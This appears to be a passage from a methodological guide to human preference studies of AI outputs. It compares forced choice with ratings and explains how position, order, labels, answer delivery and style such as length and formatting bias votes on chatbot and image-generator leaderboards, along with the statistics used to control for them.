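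Marking errors side by side produced the most agreement. In German, stating a plain preference produced hardly more agreement than judging translations one at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, whereas a plain preference requires translators to weigh accuracy against style in their heads. They also suspect that long passages make judging harder. Agreement in both side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest passages, but it did not always fall as passages grew longer.

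Side-by-side marking also made translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same mistake, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they had seen the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they had seen them together. In German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. When a translator marks a shared mistake in only one translation, only one system is penalised for an error that both made.

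Some of this improvement may come from another year of practice, because the single-translation data date from 2023 and the side-by-side data from 2024. Translators also became more consistent across translations they had not seen together, from 27% to 47% in English and from 46% to 64% in German. Song and colleagues think side-by-side work may have sharpened the translators' standards, but practice could have had the same effect. The comparison between the two side-by-side formats avoids this problem because both sets of data are from 2024.

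The plain preference worked well for ranking systems, putting nine of the ten pairs in the same order as the other two formats. The difference in the tenth pair was not significant. Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations. Marking errors is worth the extra expense if a developer needs to know what to fix.

### Recovering a known order

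Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong, so to test accuracy, researchers need outputs whose correct order they know in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create such outputs for legal work. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 complete each of 30 tasks, such as drafting a client email or analysing a complaint, at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"). The prompt applied the level to six aspects of the work, including precision, completeness and nuance. They generated 50 versions for each task and level so that the result would not depend on a single draft.

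Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, alternated between two judging formats. On one task, a lawyer scored all three outputs with an expert-written rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. On the next, the lawyer picked the better output in each of the three pairs, with no option to call a tie. No lawyer judged the same task in both formats. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

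Lawyers chose the output from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. That output won 54.2% of comparisons by rubric score, counting ties as half a win. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the intended order and the order each format produced. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the 30 tasks, the correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubrics. These averages exaggerate the gap between individual judgments in the two formats.

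Part of the exaggeration comes from pooling about 17 judgments for each pair of levels. If each lawyer independently picks the right output 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 will be right 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, a majority will be right about 64% of the time. A gap of 13 points has become one of 29. (The researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes, but averaging also reduces random error.)

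The correlation widens the gap further. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right but has an average correlation of 0. With only three levels and no ties, the correlation for one task can be only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbouring levels in an otherwise correct ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The correlations are useful to someone who plans to pool many lawyers' answers, but the win rates give a better idea of how informative a single answer is.

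The rubrics may also have been badly suited to the differences the researchers created. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate outputs on each criterion, the two scored the same in 75% of cases. The excellent output scored higher in 14% and lower in 11%. Another rubric might have separated them better, and the study did not test a simple five-point rating.

The time saved also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs make three pairs, so both formats required three judgments per task. Ten outputs make 45 pairs, which would take 86 minutes at the median speed, compared with 47 minutes for ten rubric scores. The two formats take about the same time at six outputs. When ratings are simple, a single choice may be no faster than a single rating. The painting specialists' median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and from 12 to 46 seconds for a single painting.

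### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, the higher-level output was also longer. Excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers might therefore have been recognising better work or simply favouring longer documents.

To find out, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons, each based on a pair that lawyer had already judged. The researchers kept the excellent output and generated a longer version of the weaker one at its original quality level. The target length reversed the original gap, so if the excellent output had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the target was 1,600. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, which means the lawyers now chose the output intended to be worse in most comparisons.

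They used a simple model to estimate the role of length. In the model, L is the part of the advantage linked to length, and Q is everything else:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

The original advantage above chance was 0.203. Half the drop gives L = (0.703 − 0.437)/2 = 0.133, which leaves Q = 0.203 − 0.133 = 0.070. About 66% of the advantage was therefore linked to length, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 12 lawyers (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%).

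Under the model, being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and the effects of all other differences stay the same. The second assumption is doubtful, because an AI that has to write twice as much may add useful analysis or empty padding. The 66% is also not necessarily bias, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging its substance. But in the original comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the higher-level output did not clearly strengthen as the gap in length grew, so they may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

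Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if the documents were equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the follow-up covered only some of the pairs and collected no rubric scores. Those scores might also have changed with length, so it is unclear how much of the choices' lead over rubrics would remain. Researchers who cannot rewrite their outputs can adjust for length statistically, which is part of style control.

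### When the two formats give different answers

In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate art on a Likert scale and, in a separate experiment, had 102 people make forced choices between two works. People tended to prefer human art when they had to choose, but the ratings did not reliably show this preference. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that ratings of single works may not be sensitive enough, and that comparing works is closer to how people encounter art in real life.

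The comparison may also have helped create the preference by drawing attention to differences that people would ignore in a work seen alone. A much larger rating study could help decide between these explanations, because human art should eventually show a small lead if ratings are only noisy, but not if the preference exists only when people compare.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, examined how often ratings and choices conflict on individual pairs of chatbot answers. People rated answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner. Separately, people chose the better answer or called the pair equal. Across 500 pairs, the two formats gave different results 59% of the time.

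Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs, which is about a third of the 41.5% where both produced a winner. Ratings and choices matched in 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance if they had been unrelated but equally prone to ties.

Some of the conflicts may be ordinary disagreement between people rather than raters contradicting themselves, because Bansal and colleagues collected the ratings and choices independently. They also found that the conflicting pairs tended to be close in quality, where small differences in emphasis can decide the result. In one example, the people who made choices preferred an answer for its density, while those who gave ratings marked it down for the same reason.

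The format can also change which of two systems looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer, one on AI-generated ratings and the other on AI-generated choices. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people judged the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings.

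### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement is often taken as a sign that a format is better, but raters can agree because they share a bias. Suppose a rater's impression of an image is the sum of three independent parts. One is the quality that the study is supposed to measure, with variance V. Another is a bias that all the raters share, such as a liking for bright colours, with variance S. The last is the rater's own random variation, with variance N. The correlation between two raters is then

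(V + S) / (V + S + N).

With very many raters, the random variation averages out but the shared bias remains, so the correlation between the average impression and the true quality approaches √(V / (V + S)). A format can therefore have more agreement and less accuracy:

| | V | S | N | Correlation between two raters | Correlation of the average with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy format, no shared bias | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
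| Steady format, large shared bias | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In the legal study, when two lawyers compared the same two levels of quality on the same task, usually in different drafts, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. If each independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, they would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases. A shared tendency to favour the higher level would therefore produce about the agreement observed, and that agreement does not show whether the tendency came from quality or from length.

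Lawyers with three years' experience or less picked the intended output about 75% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The first group had only three lawyers and the second had seven, so the difference could be chance. It could also mean that the most experienced lawyers valued something that the researchers' three levels did not capture. The intended order came from instructions to an AI model. A senior lawyer reviewed the approach, but the order is not an objective measure of legal quality.

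Zhao and colleagues have some evidence of accuracy as well as agreement. Their specialists discussed the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Rankings based on choices correctly separated a painting from each tier 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings. But those tiers also came from expert opinion, so they could contain the same biases.

Whether a shared tendency counts as a bias depends on the claim. If all 30 raters like bright colours and B's images are brighter, B's win on overall preference is valid. The same tendency would be a bias in a study of which image follows the prompt more closely. In that study, the makers could test both formats by editing the flood out of some of B's heron images and checking how often raters prefer the complete version or give it a higher score. They could also equalise the brightness of A's and B's images and see whether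 B's lead remains.

### Choosing a format

The format should depend on the claim being tested. B's makers want to know whether people choose B at least 55% of the time, so they should use forced choice. They could not learn this from an average rating, even a very precise one. If they also want to know whether B's images are good enough to release, they should have separate raters score a sample of those images.

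| Goal | Format | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a small difference between two systems | Forced choice between outputs for the same prompt | A check that an irrelevant feature, such as length, does not explain the result |
| Find out whether outputs are good enough | Ratings, with every point on the scale described | Unlabelled outputs of known quality, and the share of outputs at each level |
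| Rank many systems | Forced choice on a connected selection of pairs, or ratings if even that takes too long | Extra forced choices between systems with similar scores |
| Find out what is wrong with a system | Error marking, side by side where possible, or a rubric | A plain choice for the overall verdict, since the listed faults may miss what people care about |
| Track quality over several years | Forced choice against an unchanged older system, with the same prompts and the same kind of raters | Ratings beside fixed anchors, and a direct comparison of the old and new reference systems before replacing one that nearly always loses |

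## Position, order, timing and labels

After B's makers choose a format, they still have to design the screen, which can change the result. A presentation effect is a change in judgments caused by how a study shows or styles the outputs rather than by their substance. Some presentation effects are several times as large as the preference the makers hope to find.

### The advantage of coming first

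A rater who can't decide between two images may click the one they looked at first. A hurried rater may accept the first output that seems good enough and barely look at the other. Both habits favor the system whose output raters see first, which is probably the one on the left of the heron screen.

Suppose raters' preference for the content of B's images is worth 0.20 in log-odds, and the first slot is worth 0.30 to whichever image occupies it:

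| Layout | Log-odds that B wins | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| B always first | 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 | 62% |
| B always second | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 48% |
| B first in half the trials | 0.50 in one half, −0.10 in the other | 55% |

Always showing B first would widen its narrow win, and always showing A first would turn that win into a loss. Counterbalancing, which means showing each system equally often in each position, gives the 55% that B would receive on content alone.

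A counterbalanced study also measures the position effect itself. If L₁ is the log-odds that B wins when it comes first and L₂ the log-odds when it comes second, then

content preference = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

first-slot advantage = (L₁ − L₂) / 2.

Substituting 0.50 and −0.10 gives the original 0.20 and 0.30. The makers should therefore report B's win rate in each position as well as the total.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest position effects on record. Its code-editor extension showed programmers two AI suggestions for their next lines of code as they worked, one above the other in random order. Users who accepted a suggestion took the top one 86% of the time, and because the order was random, differences in quality cannot explain this. Accepting the top suggestion took one key and accepting the bottom one took two, but users waited a median of six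 seconds before accepting the top one, which suggests that they were not pressing the key by reflex. They may still have read only that suggestion. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) later reused the data and kept only votes for the bottom suggestion, to exclude people who had never looked at it. Every winner in the filtered data is therefore in the bottom position, so anyone using it has to shuffle the order again.

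When the position effect is this strong, counterbalancing no longer gives the right percentage. A share of 86% corresponds to a first-slot advantage of about 1.8. With a content preference of 0.20, B would win 88% of the time when first and 17% when second, which averages 52% instead of 55%. The formula still recovers the 0.20, but the estimate is less precise because most votes depend on the slot.

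People who deliberately compare two outputs seem less prone to position bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of AI answers in several languages, showed a random 10% of its pairs again with the sides swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers could not tell whether annotators favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had supplied the second response more often. Randomizing the order of the responses would have let them distinguish between these explanations.

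Position matters most when the options are hard to tell apart. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, White and Peek (2025) paid 30 people to pick the telescope images most similar to a reference image. The participants favoured images close to the reference on the page, especially in the last phase, when the options were very similar. White and Peek suspect that people did this when no option seemed better than the rest. Because the software placed images at random, this mostly added noise to the final similarity scores rather than biasing them.

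A few raters click the same side every time without comparing the outputs. In data analysed in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), one crowd worker clicked the left image 96 times and the right image never. If each system appears on the left in half the trials, such a rater chooses each system exactly half the time, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Excluding these raters is safer than most exclusions because it doesn't remove people for their taste. Someone who always prefers the same system will still click left on only half the trials.

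### Randomising and balancing

Tossing a coin for each trial balances positions only on average. Over 1,200 trials, B will usually come first in 47% to 53% of them. If B's win rates in the two positions differ by 15 points, that imbalance moves B's overall win rate by less than half a point. With a position effect as strong as Copilot Arena's, the same imbalance could move it by two points.

A chance imbalance in order tends to distort results more in small samples. In a pilot of 40 trials, B might come first 26 times, which would raise its expected win rate from 55% to 57%. The same problem affects results for a single prompt, since each heron prompt gets only 30 judgments.

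The makers can avoid this by balancing the positions exactly. For one rater, the software picks 20 of the 40 prompts at random and puts B on the left for those and on the right for the rest. For the next rater, it swaps the sides on every prompt. With 15 such pairs of raters, B would appear on each side in 20 of every rater's trials and in 15 of every prompt's. If a rater drops out, their replacement should get the same list.

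### Order across trials

Raters also change during a session, because they are still learning what to look for early on and get tired later. If all 30 raters saw the heron last, they would all be tired when they judged it. *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision* (Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues, 2022) recommends shuffling the order of images across participants so that learning and fatigue do not always affect the same items.

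Shuffling the order of comparisons spreads the effects of fatigue across them but does not reduce fatigue itself. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where to put labels on maps, divided 840 comparisons into batches of 84 and allowed each participant only one batch. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave each reader five pairs of literary passages from a set of 30. Reading takes longer than looking at a map, so a text study needs shorter batches.

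An item can also look better or worse because of the one before it. After a superb photograph, an ordinary picture of a heron may get a 2 instead of a 3. This matters most in rating designs, where Cooper and Yamagishi have shown how much scores depend on the other items in a test. In a forced choice, A's and B's images follow the same previous screen, so much of this effect cancels out.

A Latin square controls order in a rating study with a few systems. It is a grid in which each system appears once in every row and once in every column. Suppose four raters each score a heron from generators A, B, C and D:

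| Rater | Shown first | Shown second | Shown third | Shown fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each generator appears once in every position and comes directly after every other generator exactly once. A simpler square that starts with A, B, C, D and shifts each row by one place would also balance the positions, but B would directly follow A in three of the four rows. With an odd number of generators, balancing which one comes before each takes two squares.

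### Viewing outputs together or in turn

Showing two images one after the other makes the rater compare the one they see with their memory of the other. Showing them side by side avoids this for large differences but not for small ones. As *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) explains, a rater looking for a small difference has to memorise a detail in one image while moving their eyes to the same place in the other.

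When two images are shown in turn in the same place, any difference appears as a change at one spot. In one method described in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024), the rater holds a button to switch between a compressed image and its original. A more sensitive method alternates them ten times a second, and the rater reports which image flickers more. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) avoids flicker because flicker exaggerates faults and could bias the judgment of quality. Flicker is useful for testing whether people can detect a difference at all, but a difference visible only in flicker may never bother anyone using the product.

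Participants in *To Slide or Not to Slide* (2026), a study of immersive video, mostly preferred viewing videos side by side because it was familiar and they worried less about missing something. Many preferred switching between the videos when judging fine differences in quality, though one pointed out that this helps little when the two videos don't match. Heron images from two different generators won't match either, so side-by-side viewing suits the heron study. Switching would suit a comparison of two retouched versions of the same photograph.

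People have to listen to two sound clips one after the other. Researchers can let them switch freely between the clips, as in MUSHRA tests, or randomize which clip plays first and allow the same number of replays for each. If listeners can play each clip only once, their judgments reflect first impressions and depend on how well they remember the clips. Unlimited replays let them search for faults they would otherwise miss.

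### Size, loudness and the visible prompt

*Users prefer Guetzli JPEG over same-sized libjpeg* (2017), a comparison of two ways to compress photographs, ran every session on one calibrated 27-inch monitor, with participants seated three to four picture heights away. Online studies can't control the screen or viewing distance, so a rater on a phone may miss plastic-looking feathers that are obvious on a large screen. A small screen doesn't directly favour either system when both images appear on it, but it hides details that one system may render better. Study designers should require a minimum window size and record which device each rater used.

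Cropping and scaling can favour one image. If A makes square images and B makes wide ones, cropping B's heron to a square might remove the flooded cars that the prompt asked for. Shrinking it to A's width would keep the cars but make everything smaller. Giving both images the same area without cropping is a reasonable compromise. If raters can zoom, the control should work the same way on both images. Bylinskii and colleagues suggest piloting a few image sizes and spacings to see whether the answers change.

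For sound, the equivalent setting is loudness. In *Improved Normalizing Flow-Based Speech Enhancement using an All-pole Gammatone Filterbank* (2022), different systems' versions of a single recording ranged from −17 to −24 on a standard loudness scale measured in decibels, a fivefold difference in power. The researchers therefore matched the loudness of the outputs, and of the leftover background noise, before the listening test. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which collected 449 judgments of speech from 15 listeners, treats loudness as something people readily notice but not as evidence of better speech.

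*Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026) matched loudness too, because it tested which tonal balance people preferred. Its eight listeners judged every pair twice, in case they tended to pick "A" or "B" when unsure. Repeating a pair cancels that bias only if the two versions swap labels the second time.

Whether raters see the prompt determines what they can judge. Participants in *FOCUS* saw the prompt beside both images because they had to say which image matched it better. In *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the system expanded each rater's request into several longer prompts, but raters saw only the resulting images. If they had read the expanded prompts, they might have judged how well each image followed those prompts instead of how well it met their own wishes. The makers of B should show the user's original request, even if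 B rewrites it internally. Adding a labelled reference image would further change what raters judge, as a reference recording did in the speech tests, where listeners marked down voices for differing from it.

### How an answer arrives

A chatbot usually streams its answer, showing the text as the model writes it. An operator can instead store an answer and show it all at once when someone asks the same question again. People may judge the same text differently depending on which way it is shown.

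A coding error on compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, made it possible to measure the effect. Visitors to the site see two anonymous answers side by side and learn the models' names only after giving feedback (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). From March 2026, when a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer or replay the stored one. The designers meant replays to imitate streaming, but the code cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

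In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the votes and found that replayed answers, which appeared instantly, won only 22% of the time against fresh answers when the visitor picked a winner. Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered the chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 17 to 34). The arena's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable.

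The researchers also found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. These texts won 57% of the votes when streamed and 29% when replayed, a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds, which is six times the content preference in the heron example. Voters were more likely to call the replayed text superficial or incorrect and less likely to call it complete, so one could not tell from their stated reasons that the delivery had influenced them.

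Only part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer still streaming on the other side of the screen. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers in fully streamed pairs. The rate for replays was 1.4 percentage points lower, even when both answers in the pair were replays. People may have thought an instant answer took less effort, or they may have found streamed text easier to follow, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Only repeated questions could trigger a replay, and many of them were short or set by teachers, so the size of the effect may differ for longer, original requests.

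Ordinary delay had no such effect on votes. Chen and colleagues used days when congestion at a model's provider slowed answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Doubling the time a streamed answer took changed its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 points. This rules out a large benefit from slowness, but not a loss as big as the margin B's makers are looking for.

Doubling the wait for a reply lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%, and most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, people were also less likely to continue after congestion slowed a reply. A vote between two answers can't capture this effect when both are slow, so a developer who cares about speed also has to measure continued use.

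Scale AI found that answers with longer loading times won more often on its leaderboard, even after it adjusted for length and formatting, and suggested that users take a wait as a sign of careful thought. Those data are observational, and slower models may give better answers in ways the adjustment missed. The congestion data are better evidence about the effect of delay itself. However, Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people rated answers as more thoughtful after waiting nine seconds for the first word instead of two, so a pause before the text starts may affect ratings differently from slow writing.

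Speed can also affect which pairs get votes. Copilot Arena held back both suggestions until the slower one was ready, so the faster model's suggestion didn't appear first. But the longer users waited, the more often they accepted neither, so the votes under-represent slow pairs. For the heron study, the simplest solution is to generate all the images in advance and show each pair together.

### Labels and failed blinding

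A label saying who made an output can change how people judge it. Haverals and Martin used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one small incident in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of the retellings, then asked 556 people which of the two versions better matched the named style.

| What readers saw | Share choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|
| No authors named | 55.3% |
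| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Labels swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three groups, and the labels moved the result by 13.7 points. The formulas for position work here too, with the "human" label in place of the first slot. They give a content preference of 0.19 for the AI passages and an advantage of 0.28 for the "human" label. A content preference of 0.19 corresponds to a win rate of 54.7%, close to the 55.3% from readers who saw no labels.

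One label named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so a celebrated author's prestige, rather than human authorship alone, may account for some of the effect. Haverals and Martin tested more neutral labels only on AI judges, and the bias remained. They also asked about matching a style, which is narrower than preference.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 when labelled as human, 4.52 when labelled as AI and 4.37 without a label. With about 250 readers in three groups, these results are compatible with a true difference of half a point between the human and AI labels. Each reader saw only one kind of label, whereas Haverals and Martin put both labels on the same screen, which made the contrast hard to ignore. The two findings may therefore conflict less than they appear to. Showing labels adds little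 to a preference study unless its claim is about labelled outputs.

Blinding, or hiding the systems' names, prevents these effects only if raters can't work out which system is which. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that if the new method always appears on the right, participants may guess that it is new and favour it, perhaps to please the researchers. A file name, watermark or distinctive style can also reveal which system produced an output. Scale AI noticed that some models' answers often arrived without the usual formatting, which a regular user could learn to recognise. Several arenas reveal the models' names after each vote, so frequent visitors get repeated practice at identifying them.

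Counterbalancing the sides does not remove the bias that arises when raters recognise a system by its style, because the style moves with the system. For example, if half the raters recognise B's glossy colours, and knowing that B is the new version adds 0.30 to their log-odds of choosing it, they pick B 62% of the time. The other raters pick B 55% of the time, so its overall share rises from 55% to 59%.

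The makers can remove watermarks and file names, but they can't remove B's style without changing the images they want to test. They can recruit people who have used neither version, unless they want to make a claim about existing users. At the end of the session, they can ask raters which images they think came from the newer version and why. A correct guess is weak evidence of recognition, since a rater who prefers B's images may assume that the better ones are newer. A reason such as "the new one always does that orange sky" is stronger evidence.

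### Settings for the heron study

The makers can write these settings into the plan before the pilot. The sound and streaming entries apply to studies of audio and text.

| | Fix | Randomise or balance | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Side-by-side layout and the gap between images | B on the left for half of each rater's trials and half of each prompt's | Side of each image and side clicked |
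| Order | Number of trials and timing of breaks | Order of prompts for each rater | Trial number and response time |
| Display | Image area, cropping, zoom controls and the wording of the visible prompt | Nothing, if both images share a screen | Device, window size and use of zoom |
| Sound | Loudness and number of replays allowed | Which clip plays first | How much of each clip the rater heard |
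| Timing | Both outputs appear together, and text streams at the same pace | Nothing, unless delay is under study | Loading time, streaming speed and any use of stored answers |
| Labels | Neutral names, with no watermarks or file names | Nothing, unless labels are under study | Raters' guesses about the source, asked after the last trial |

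## Length, formatting and tone

Researchers can balance the effect of position by showing each system's output on the left in half the trials, but they can't balance length, headings, emoji or a cheerful tone this way. These features are part of the output, so they help or hurt a system wherever its answer appears. They may also be part of what makes an answer good. Raters may prefer a 600-word answer to a 200-word one because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.

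### Do longer answers win?

Large differences in length go with lopsided votes. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the left-hand answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Tokens are the words and parts of words that language models process.)

Other studies have found a weaker pattern or none. In *PARIKSHA*, which limited answers to 300 words, people slightly favoured the longer of two answers. This tendency grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words, perhaps because some of the longest answers contained gibberish. Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers. Researchers therefore have to measure in their own data whether length favours one system.

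### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Style control adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))).

Each z is the difference between B's answer and A's on one feature, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each γ is the change in the log-odds of a win that goes with one unit of that difference. Software estimates the systems' scores and the γs together. Setting every z to zero gives the predicted win rate for two answers with the same style.

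The features need a common scale, because answers can differ by hundreds of tokens but only a few headings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the 2024 post that introduced style control to Chatbot Arena, divides each difference by the total for the two answers:

(length_B − length_A) / (length_B + length_A).

On this measure, a 20-token gap is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500. Standardising the result, so that one unit is one standard deviation, makes the γs for different features comparable. Some researchers standardise the raw difference instead, so their coefficients can't be compared with LMSYS's.

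Style control can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wordy chatbot and a terse one answer 1,000 prompts, with one vote on each:

| | Votes | Wins for the wordy chatbot | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy chatbot's answer is longer | 800 | 440 | 55% | 0.20 |
| Terse chatbot's answer is longer | 200 | 80 | 40% | −0.41 |
| All votes | 1,000 | 520 | 52% | 0.08 |

Let z be 1 when the wordy chatbot's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. If d is the wordy chatbot's score minus the terse one's, then d + γ = 0.20 and d − γ = −0.41. Solving these gives γ = 0.30 and d = −0.10. The wordy chatbot wins 52% of the actual votes, but the model predicts that it would win only 47% against answers of equal length.

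A similar reversal happened at the top of Scale AI's ranking in September 2025. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for length alone also dropped Gemini to fourth.

The arithmetic is the same as for the position effect, but the evidence is weaker because the lengths in the table were not assigned at random, as positions are. The terse chatbot may write more on subjects it answers more accurately, in which case part of the 0.30 reflects accuracy.

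The calculation also needs votes in both rows. If the wordy chatbot's answers were always longer by the same amount, no analysis of these two systems could separate its score from the effect of length. A leaderboard with many systems can estimate γ from other pairs and apply it to this one, but this assumes that length has the same effect in every pair.

### Style on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS controlled for length and for Markdown headings, lists and bold text. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, which means an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

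When LMSYS applied all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone raised it to 8th, so length was not the main factor for every model.

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone. An AI model labelled the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies won 64% of comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. When Arena controlled for emoji and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

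The 64% overstates the effect of cheerfulness alone because it isn't adjusted for which models wrote the cheerful replies or how good those replies were. Fradkin and colleagues later estimated the value of a positive tone with the model, length, formatting and accuracy held constant. Their coefficient of 0.04 implies a win rate of about 51%.

Arena currently publishes rankings with and without style control for text, image understanding, search and documents, but only one version for image generation and video. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena switched the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

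Arena also uses the regression to correct for other influences. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the left-hand answer and any model from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Researchers can run the same kind of regression on their own data with *Arena-Rank*, a free software package that Arena released under its former name, LMArena.

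### Formatting on compar:IA

The French arena compar:IA also applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They measured only the text that was visible when each person voted. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature:

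| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | 16.8% |

The figures in the first column overlap because an answer with many headings usually has bold text and lists too. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating any one figure as the contribution of a single feature. The estimates that changed least between versions of the analysis were those for bold text and for variety of vocabulary, which is nearly unrelated to length in these data.

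Each effect is small in a single vote. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% win rate to 52.6%. But a model that uses a lot of bold text benefits across many votes, and with 116 models in the ranking, a small change in score can move it many places. After full control, 36 models moved by ten places or more. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

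These effects are averages, and they vary between tasks and conversations. Code blocks were associated with more wins on coding requests and fewer on writing requests. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among pairs of short answers, compared with 6% among pairs of long answers. A model with a single coefficient for length therefore corrects too little in some comparisons and too much in others.

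Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. This may be because readers rely less on visual cues once they have seen more of what a chatbot can do. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who vote later may differ in other ways.

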